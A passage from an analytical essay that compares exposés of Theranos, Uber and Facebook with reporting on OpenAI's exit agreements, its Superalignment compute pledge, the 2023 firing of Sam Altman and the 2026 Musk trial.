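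The choice between these plots matters for policy. People who see a story of lost innocence will want to restore the old structure, as Musk asked the court to do, while those who see a tragedy may see little point in doing anything. Neither plot draws much attention to less dramatic questions, such as who may inspect a model before its release.

### Endings before the outcome

Oppenheimer's biographers know about Hiroshima, but nobody knows yet what Hassabis's work will lead to, and Mohan and Chain praise Mallaby in The Wire for declining to say. Comparing Hassabis to Oppenheimer still suggests an ending, because every reader knows what happened after the physicists succeeded. Mohan and Chain themselves write that Hassabis "built the machine anyway", which sounds as if they are judging him for a disaster that has not happened.

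Publication dates affect the story of OpenAI too. Hagey's and Hao's books both came out in May 2025, the month the company said its nonprofit would stay in control. A history that stopped in December 2024 could end with OpenAI breaking away from its charity, while one that stops in December 2026 has to explain why the charity is the richest in the country and can still choose the board through its Class N shares. If the foundation's directors one day block a profitable model because it is dangerous, historians will probably treat those shares as a turning point. Otherwise, they may not mention them.

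Waiting for the outcome helps a writer judge a warning less than it seems. Suppose a safety researcher correctly tells a lab that releasing a certain model carries a 10 percent chance of serious harm, and the lab releases it. In the nine cases out of ten where no harm follows, writers portray the researcher as a minor character who worried too much, and in the tenth as a prophet nobody heeded. The advice was equally good in every case, so a writer can judge it only from what the lab knew when it made the decision, and can start investigating that before the outcome is known.

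## The Theranos, Uber and Facebook exposés as models

Investigative reporters specialise in finding out what a company knew and when, and those who write about AI labs can borrow from well-known books on Theranos, Uber and Facebook. But the three companies did different things wrong. Stephenson observes in *The Cult of the Founder* that it is easy in retrospect to see a start-up's rise and fall as a kind of morality play. That view hides the fact that a fraud and a company that ignores its own researchers need different remedies.

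### What each company hid

John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) grew out of articles he began publishing in The Wall Street Journal in October 2015. Theranos said it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Laboratory staff told Carreyrou that the company's own machine ran only a fraction of those tests, and unreliably, while ordinary commercial analysers ran the rest. He gave blood to both Theranos and a conventional laboratory, and the results differed. Theranos later voided two years of results from its machine, but some patients had already received false alarms about their health.

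Uber's product worked, and the company would have offered much the same ride if it had obeyed the law and employed decent managers. In *Super Pumped* (2019), Mike Isaac of The New York Times describes how Uber broke rules to spread its service. A program called Greyball identified officials who were trying to catch Uber drivers and showed them a false version of the app, with cars that didn't exist. According to CrimeReads, an employee brought Isaac documentation of illegal tracking programs, and Uber also deceived Apple and targeted journalists. Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, wrote in February 2017 that a manager had propositioned her and that human resources had declined to punish him.

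Two books give the best-known accounts of Facebook. Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang of The New York Times interviewed more than 400 people for *An Ugly Truth* (2021). *Careless People* (2025) is a memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at the company. Both describe executives who heard warnings about serious harm, including incitement against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, and put growth first. *An Ugly Truth* takes its title from a 2016 memo in which the executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that anything that connected more people was "*de facto* good", even if somebody died in an attack planned on Facebook. Bosworth later said he had meant to provoke a discussion.

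| | Theranos | Uber | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks | Laboratory staff | Engineers and other employees | Security and policy staff, executives |
| What the company hid | Its machine was unreliable | Tools for evading officials, complaints of harassment | How much its managers knew about the harm |
| What proves it | A second blood test, inspections | Internal documents, Fowler's account | Memos, internal warnings |
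| Who suffers | Patients and investors | Staff, competitors and regulators | Users, and people whom users attack |
| Effect of a product that works better | Removes the harm | Makes little difference | Can increase the harm |

### When the product works

The Theranos exposé is a suitable model for reporting on complaints that AI companies oversell their technology. Karen Hao told Scientific American in 2025 that the quest for AGI is "a faith-based idea", and that a remote possibility can't justify the damage the industry is doing now. A reporter can test specific claims much as Carreyrou did, by checking whether a company staged a demonstration or whether a model can repeat an impressive result without help.

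The model is wrong, however, as a description of the technology. AI systems in late 2026 do difficult and valuable work, and some of it is dangerous in the wrong hands. Zvi reports in *OpenAI #16* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that Anthropic joined with leading cybersecurity companies to fix them. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also changed how the labs work. A chart in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August.

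Spending alone would be weak evidence, since WeWork also spent freely. But outsiders can check whether a software flaw is real as easily as they can check a blood test, because an engineer at another company can try the attack and see whether it works.

Theranos's machine endangered patients because it didn't work. With Mythos, the danger would come from the model working, because a model that can find flaws in a system for its defenders can also find them for attackers. Proof that a lab had exaggerated this ability would therefore be fairly good news for everyone except its investors.

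Hao's doubts about AGI don't remove that danger, because a model only has to be good at hacking to pose it. Transformer's *Book review* also objects that she dismisses AGI because nobody can define intelligence cleanly, although OpenAI defines AGI by a system's ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Carreyrou's method is more useful for a lab's safety claims. A company may sell a very capable model with safeguards that fail, as OpenAI's can in long conversations. If the company says its model refuses to help attackers, outside testers can check the claim. A Theranos-style investigation would look for safeguards that fail in a product that otherwise works.

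### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which is hard to sell when a company is private. In its exit papers, OpenAI (2024) told people who resigned to sign a release within 60 days to keep equity they had already earned. They got nothing else for signing. The release barred them from disclosing its terms and from making disparaging statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation. If they broke it, the company could take the equity back.

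Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. She wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have.

Piper's second report (reposted by North County Cruisers) came out on 22 May and included documents that made this harder to believe. The papers that set up the holding company for staff equity gave OpenAI several ways to cancel vested equity or block its sale. Altman had signed them in three places, and they were dated 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had signed the exit letter, told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month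 earlier.

Piper also had emails showing how OpenAI pressured individuals. OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that refusing could affect their equity and added, "we're just doing things by the book." Another former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then told him it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff can sell their shares. OpenAI could therefore let him keep his equity while making it almost impossible to sell. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back equity may have been accurate, but it did not address this threat.

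This episode fits the Uber model well. Insiders supplied documents that contradicted the company's public account, and the people under pressure were its own staff. But agreements that silence former employees are common. Theranos's lawyers used them against Carreyrou's sources. In March 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, used a clause in Wynn-Williams's severance agreement to get an arbitrator to stop her promoting her book. Meta called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations. OpenAI went further by threatening to take away pay that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Piper that this was "egregious and unusual".

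The release did allow former staff to give information to government agencies. But in 2024 AI companies did not need approval from any American agency to launch a model, so a public warning might have been the only kind with any effect.

The threat also made silence uninformative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has a 30 percent chance of hiding a serious safety problem. Former staff who are free to speak would reveal such a problem 80 percent of the time, but those who could lose their equity would reveal it only 10 percent of the time. Assume also that nobody raises false alarms. Silence from staff who are free to speak then lowers the chance of a hidden problem from 30 to 8 percent (0.06 ÷ 0.76), while silence from staff under threat lowers it only to 28 percent (0.27 ÷ 0.97).

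By 22 May OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses and release former employees from them, except where the obligation was mutual. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them support part of Musk's case against the company. Fortune reported that their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old terms, filing the brief could have put their equity at risk.

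### Did Altman know?

Transformer's *Book review* finds Keach Hagey sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word in *The Optimist*, especially on the exit agreements. It praises Hao's *Empire of AI* for being "unsparing" in presenting the agreements as another case of Altman's lying.

Hao describes the agreements as one of a series of crises that May, according to a chapter summary on Pedro Doria's website. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the actress Scarlett Johansson was accusing OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice very similar to hers. At a later staff meeting, Altman conceded that the problem with the equity papers was broader and older than the company's leaders had first said. Some employees began to wonder whether the directors had been right to fire him in 2023.

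The documents prove that the clauses existed and that OpenAI used them to threaten people. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes the signatures as a sign that Altman knew about the clauses. That inference is reasonable but weaker than proof, since chief executives don't always read the long documents that lawyers draft for them to sign. OpenAI could have helped its case by explaining how the clauses got there without his knowledge, but it did not answer directly when Vox asked.

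Hao also cites colleagues at several companies who had complained that Altman said untrue things. Those complaints make it more likely that he lied about the exit papers. But a writer who uses them to conclude that he lied can't then treat the exit papers as independent evidence of his dishonesty, because that counts the older complaints twice.

Ending an account with Altman's apology is a worse mistake, because it leaves out the best evidence. The apology included a factual denial, and four days later there were documents to check it against.

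Whether Altman knew may matter less for AI safety than either treatment suggests, because a board that depends on employees to report danger should worry in both cases. If he knew, he misled his staff about a threat to their savings. If he didn't, OpenAI's chief executive was unaware for more than a year that papers he had signed could be used to silence the people best placed to warn him and everyone else.

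### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*). The New Yorker, which Zvi quotes at length, put the potential value of that computing power at more than a billion dollars.

The team lasted ten months. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cited Bloomberg's report of 17 May 2024 that OpenAI had dissolved it. The company reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Leike complained that products had come before safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

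Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to its share. OpenAI's leaders had routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Four people later told The New Yorker that the actual figure was 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

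Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A share of 1 to 2 percent would break the promise under the first two readings, but not yet under the third.

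The percentages may refer to different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while The New Yorker's sources gave a share of the company's compute, which was growing. If the total had doubled by the time they were describing, 2 percent of it would equal 4 percent of the earlier amount, which is close to 5 percent.

But no reading of the commitment explains why OpenAI closed the team before it could receive the rest of the compute, unless other teams were to get it. The 2023 announcement did say that many teams would contribute. But it dedicated the compute to controlling superintelligence, and described the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. In the summer of 2024 Altman instead described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. According to The New Yorker,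 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told Leike to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

The Facebook model suits this episode best because people whose job was to worry about harm say that managers prioritized products. Later that year, others at OpenAI similarly complained that the company had released its o1 model too early, as Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*.

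The evidence about the Superalignment team's compute is weaker than the evidence about the exit agreements. Reporters published the signed exit papers, but for the compute they had to rely on what people told them, mostly anonymously. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing vested equity, so the exit agreements made it harder to establish what had happened to the team.

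Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost. Readers of that account may see the shortage as revenge. One source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Murati's remark fits that account better, because a company that never budgeted for its promise could have broken it without any quarrel. Both accounts may be true. Several sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, so his loss of influence would have hurt the team even if nobody meant to punish him.

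OpenAI had a respectable scientific defence for changing course, because researchers can't easily test a method for controlling a system that doesn't exist. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, favoured rigorous tests of models in development over theoretical work on future ones. But the Superalignment team also did experiments, and in December 2023 it published results from using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. If OpenAI had changed its mind about the research, it could have said so and withdrawn the pledge. According to The New Yorker, Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that researchers had stayed partly because of it.

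### Reporting on a harm that has not happened

When Frenkel and Kang wrote about Myanmar, the violence had already happened, and Facebook had admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its network to incite violence there. The harm people fear from superintelligence has not happened, so reporters have no victims to interview. They may be able to prove that a lab cut a week from its safety tests, but they cannot prove that the extra week would have uncovered a danger.

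Exposés also depend on a company knowing something it hasn't told the public, and an AI lab may have no such secret. Theranos had quality-control data showing that its machine failed, and kept it from patients. OpenAI wrote on its own website, in the Superalignment announcement, that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that the company had no solution for controlling it.

Hao deals with the difficulty by putting the future risk aside. She told Scientific American that she doesn't believe AI will develop agency, and her book concentrates on harm she could document, such as the trauma of Kenyan workers who read violent and abusive text to help build OpenAI's filters. Concentrating on documented harm is a good rule for reporters but an unreliable way to rank dangers, because how easily a reporter can document a harm has little to do with how large it will be. Transformer's reviewer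 complains that Hao treats catastrophe as a distraction, "as though risks shouldn't be addressed until they're on our doorstep".

In Hao's telling, a warning can itself look like misconduct. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, she presents Altman's talk of long-term risk in his Senate testimony as drawing attention away from the damage OpenAI is already doing. The reviewer thinks her argument about empire needs a supervillain, though he grants that the facts behind her portrait are compelling. Altman may well have found the warnings convenient, but that doesn't affect whether they were true.

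Defenders of the exposé can reasonably reply that although nobody can observe how a lab will handle a dangerous superintelligence, reporters can find out how it handled smaller risks when it thought nobody was looking. Similarly, American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence since 1976, so that safety officials can learn from them without waiting for a crash. In one near miss for an AI lab, The New Yorker reported, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. No catastrophe followed, but the episode showed that a commercial partner could skip the review.

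Such evidence is strongest where the old conflict resembles the future one. The Superalignment team wanted chips that OpenAI could also use for products, and a lab that finds an unexpected danger in a nearly finished model will face the same choice between safety and products. It may behave better because the danger will be more obvious, or worse because it will have more to lose from a delay. The exit agreements are less direct evidence of how OpenAI would make that choice, but they bear on whether anyone outside would hear about it.

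Five days after the first report on its exit agreements, OpenAI released most former staff from them. Publicity did not bring back the Superalignment team. Releasing the staff did the company little harm beyond embarrassment, while restoring the team would have taken a large amount of scarce computing power away from products. This is a small sample, but it suggests that exposure works best when the remedy requires little sacrifice from the company, which is often not true of serious safety measures.

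Reporters can still test a lab's promises before anything goes wrong. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. According to Hao, by May 2024 OpenAI had set an aggressive launch schedule for GPT-4o that left little time for the team testing it for dangerous abilities. For each new model, a reporter could ask whether OpenAI set the launch date before or after the testers finished, and whether the testers had the power to change it.

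## The firing of Sam Altman as a boardroom story

Safety testers can hold up a release only if somebody who outranks the chief executive will support them. At OpenAI in 2023, only the nonprofit's board outranked Altman. The board dismissed him that November, but he was back in charge five days later. Hagey and Hao reconstruct the episode in detail, and a feature film about it opens on 25 December 2026.

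### 17 to 22 November 2023

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independents voted to remove Altman.

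OpenAI (2023) announced the decision to fire Altman on Friday 17 November. The board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement contained no example of this. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Altman had spoken at a summit of Asian and Pacific business leaders the day before. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned that day.

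Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", a phrase Zvi quotes from the *New Yorker* investigation. He told the magazine's reporters that he had urged everyone to relax, but according to his phone records, he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day.

By Sunday 19 November, Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

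Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. It was already Wednesday on the East Coast, which may be why Good Morning America counts four days and other accounts count five. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

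### The effective altruist theory

The board had given its reason on the first day, but few people found it satisfying because it came without an example. Outsiders came up with their own explanations, and one of the earliest was that effective altruists had plotted the firing. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do so.

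Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, and McCauley had been a trustee of one of its charities. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's caution and criticised OpenAI. In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board.

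Events after the firing made the theory seem more plausible. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

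Still, Toner and McCauley had only two votes out of six. They needed Sutskever and D'Angelo, and nobody has produced good evidence that either man acted for the movement. According to Transformer's *Book review*, Hagey found that Murati and Sutskever, not the independent directors, started the effort to remove Altman. Hao's reporting largely supports this. Murati complained at length about Altman's "toxic" management. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He thought it wasn't feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

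The merger proposal is also weak evidence of why the directors fired Altman, because it came after the firing. By then they urgently needed someone to run a company whose staff were in revolt, and Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's research. If they had planned all along to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have dealt with the practical obstacles first.

The directors' beliefs may still have affected how much they were willing to risk. Sutskever recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. The nonprofit's mission was to benefit humanity, and a charity can in principle serve its purpose by closing a business, though her answer sounds fanatical in a story about saving a company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances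 in which she would be right, but he didn't think these were among them.

### Safety against commerce

Others saw a battle between employees who feared AI and employees who wanted to sell it, whom Hao calls Doomers and Boomers. The notes to Keen On America, a podcast on which Hagey discussed her book, also attribute the firing to tension between safety advocates and commercial interests, but add that the board believed it had seen "a pattern of deliberate deception".

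The tension did exist. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, a former employee named Campbell testified that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without the company's safety work. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Murati and Sutskever also linked their doubts about Altman to the technology. Fortune (2025), citing Hao's reporting, quotes Murati as saying she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button". Both were worried about who should control a dangerous technology, and someone could share that worry while agreeing with Altman about how fast to build it.

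The board's choice of successors fits this theory poorly. Its announcement praised Murati for leading the company's research, product and safety work, and she had overseen the development of ChatGPT. Directors who wanted to stop OpenAI from selling AI are unlikely to have promoted her. Shear was a more plausible choice for people who wanted to slow AI development, which he had publicly favoured. But he wrote on taking the job that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and he had little reason to play down a motive he would have sympathised with.

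The staff did not divide neatly either. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, called on the board to resign. Altman is also hard to assign to a camp. According to I'd Rather Be Writing, none of Hao's interviewees could say for certain what he believed, because he seemed to agree with whomever he was talking to. If so, the two camps shared a complaint about his honesty.

### A loss of trust

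*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's fullest public account, which she gave on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but that after years of this the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She said he had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also said that after her paper appeared, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

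OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the original announcement had accurately given the board's reasons for firing Altman. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast the company was developing them, or how its finances stood. WilmerHale thought that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

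Both sides could therefore say that the review had cleared them. OpenAI published only a summary, which, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, never explained what had caused the loss of trust. The directors who oversaw the review got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but also that he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

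#### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's deposition contains the most specific evidence. As best Sutskever could remember, D'Angelo asked him for screenshots to support his complaints. Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. He wrote another about Brockman, which may be why the *New Yorker* reporters counted about seventy pages in all. He sent the Altman memo in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions about removing him] disappear".

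On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. But most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever replied "It didn't occur to me" when OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several people whose experiences he described.

One item concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model. OpenAI ran a deployment safety board with Microsoft. Under the heading of lying, Sutskever reported what Altman had told Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at OpenAI, thought the model had to go before that safety board. Sutskever never asked Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or even whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew at the time. He said the episode had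 taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

He also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. The two people who started the move against Altman therefore knew a version of the story before the press published it, so their complaints are less independent of the earlier ones than the dates of the newspaper reports suggest.

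The memo still has some value as evidence. Sutskever had firsthand knowledge of one serious complaint, that Altman told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors also had their own experiences to compare with his. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain from damaging it. But most of the memo's evidence came from Murati, so it adds little independent support for her complaints.

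#### The trial

Murati repeated her main complaint under oath in recorded testimony that the jury heard on 6 May 2026. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos Murati described to Musk, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because Musk had left the board before she joined the company. Murati now runs a competing AI company, though her complaints date from before she founded it.

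Altman denied the charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", spoke of misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations.

Musk was suing over his donations to OpenAI's nonprofit, but his lawyers also emphasized Altman's firing. In closing, Steve Molo told the jury that OpenAI's side could not win if jurors didn't believe Altman (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid into the nonprofit (Ruwitch, 2026). He also asked the court to remove Brockman and Altman from their jobs permanently, after the directors' firing of Altman had lasted five days.

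After three weeks in which each side attacked the other's character, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't have to decide whether Altman was honest. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains. She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations, according to Fortune (2026).

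Sworn testimony at the trial supported the third explanation, which the evidence supports best. Four directors stopped believing Altman, and so did at least one of the executives closest to him. It is much less certain that he deliberately deceived them on any particular occasion, because the board heard about so many of the incidents through Murati and Altman never got to answer the complaints before the vote.

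### Apple in 1985 and Uber in 2017

Commentators quickly compared Altman with Steve Jobs, whose removal from power at Apple is the most famous boardroom story in Silicon Valley. In 1985 Jobs was Apple's chairman and ran its Macintosh division, and John Sculley, whom he had recruited from Pepsi, was chief executive. Macintosh sales were far below forecast, and when the two men fell out, the board supported Sculley. Jobs tried to organise a coup for when Sculley was due to be in China, but another executive warned Sculley. He cancelled the trip and asked his senior managers to choose between him and Jobs, and they chose Sculley. Jobs lost his division at the end of May and resigned as chairman in September.

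Uber's investors forced Travis Kalanick out. In June 2017, after Susan Fowler's account of sexual harassment and months of other scandals, two partners from the venture capital firm Benchmark met him at a Chicago hotel with a letter from five large shareholders demanding that he resign. He argued for hours, then gave in. More than a thousand employees later signed a petition to bring him back in an operating role, but they were at most about a tenth of the staff.

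| | Jobs, Apple, 1985 | Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Altman, OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Chief executive, with the board's support | Five large investors | Four of six directors |
| Founder's formal power | Chairman and largest individual shareholder | Board seat and special voting shares | One board seat, no direct equity |
| Main investors | Didn't rescue him | Led the move | Microsoft offered him a job |
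| Employees | Senior managers chose Sculley | A minority wanted him back | More than 90 percent threatened to leave |
| Result | Resigned; back at Apple about 11 years later | Resigned; kept his board seat until 2019 | Back in five days |

Formal rights did not decide these contests. Kalanick lost even though he had the strongest formal position and he and his allies had enough votes to resist, while Altman won with almost no formal rights.

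The companies' assets help explain the difference. Apple in 1985 had factories and dealers, and Uber had millions of customers, none of which an engineer could take to a competitor. Much of OpenAI's value was in the skills of a few hundred people whom Microsoft was willing to hire together. Personality may also have contributed, since Altman was better liked than Kalanick, and an executive has an advantage in a crisis when many employees owe him favours.

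Jobs's story also affects how people expect such a scene to end. He returned to Apple and made it enormously successful, so readers tend to see the directors of 1985 as fools who threw out a genius. Isaacson's biography helped establish that version, although Jobs himself said that being fired was the best thing that could have happened to him. A board that removes a founder now faces an audience that expects the founder to be right. In the summer after his resignation, Kalanick reportedly told colleagues that he was "Steve Jobs-ing it", but he never got his job back.

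### What the showdown leaves out

The firing suits a narrative writer better than most events in business. It had factions, reversals and a deadline, since Microsoft wanted an answer before the stock market opened on Monday. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* records that Murati supplied the evidence against Altman and then, as interim chief executive, championed his return. Sutskever voted to remove him and three days later signed a letter demanding him back. In 2026, jurors saw the text message in which Altman, still locked out, asked whether things were going well or badly. Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad," and the exchange became a widespread internet joke, according to Fortune (2026).

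In a scene like this, the result depends on who was bolder or better liked. Hagey instead concludes that people without formal rights over OpenAI still had power over it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and most employees had no vote either.

The timing of the vote also depended on the size of the board. OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left that year for separate reasons, and the others couldn't agree on replacements, so a majority fell from five votes to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors would have been one vote short in January, but by November they had enough. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for such a change. A writer who explains the date by the mounting tension between him and Altman will miss the change in the board.

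The board had full legal authority to fire Altman. OpenAI's announcement called the nonprofit the "overall governing body" for everything the company did, and its founders had designed it that way. According to a passage from the *New Yorker* investigation reprinted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, the board had a duty to put the safety of humanity before the company's success. No shareholder could outvote the directors. But they didn't control what OpenAI most needed, its researchers and Microsoft's computers.

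On the Monday after the firing, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data and the rights to OpenAI's technology, and was "below them, above them, around them". Leaving OpenAI would previously have meant giving up a valuable job on principle, but his job offer let employees threaten to leave with little risk. If the threat worked, they wouldn't have to go.

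OpenAI's employees also had a lot to lose if Altman stayed away. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without him. Employees who left also risked losing equity under exit agreements that weren't yet public.

The letter is therefore poor evidence of how far the staff trusted Altman. Suppose half of them trusted him and all of those signed. If 90 percent of the others also signed, to protect their shares or because their colleagues were watching, 95 percent of the company would have signed, which is about the proportion that did. Nobody knows the real division, and the letter can't show it if employees would have signed whether or not they trusted him.

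The directors weakened their own position. WilmerHale found that they had rushed, had not warned any important stakeholders and had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. Sutskever said much the same under oath, blaming the rush on the board's inexperience. He hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The directors acted in secret because he and Murati feared what Altman would do if he found out. As a result, on Friday evening nobody outside a very small group was ready to defend the decision, and the directors still declined to give examples. Their lawyers may have advised silence. Employees who heard an account of the firing from Altman's side, but only a sentence about candour from the board, had little reason to support the directors.

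Altman did not win everything. He stayed off the board until March 2024, one of the four directors who had voted against him kept his seat, and OpenAI adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes Taylor, the new chairman, saying that trust had broken down between the old board and both Altman and Brockman. These changes matter more to the next safety dispute than the text messages do, though they would make a slow ending to the story.

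### How far it was about AI safety

Whether the firing was about safety depends on what counts as safety. OpenAI's researchers disagreed about their work, and during the week of the firing Reuters reported that some of them had written to the board about a possible breakthrough called Q*, which they thought could be dangerous. The story spread widely because it offered a secret frightening enough to justify the firing, which the board's statement had not. WilmerHale's findings make that explanation unlikely. Sutskever's dispute with Altman over Pachocki does not look like an argument about safety either. Sutskever resented Pachocki's promotion, and the dispute was about who would lead research.

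Decisions about releases had more to do with the firing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Hagey's account, which traces the directors' distrust to the winter of 2022, when Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. The directors also learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Even so, there is no sign that they fired Altman to stop a particular model. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo eleven days earlier, and the directors didn't withdraw it.

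The main issue was oversight of the chief executive, which connects the firing to safety more closely than it might appear from WilmerHale's summary. The firm found no concern about product safety, but it also confirmed the board's stated reason, that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the directors in their responsibilities, which included making sure AGI would benefit humanity. Directors who can't rely on what they are told about a safety review don't know whether a product is safe, and may have no complaint about a specific product.

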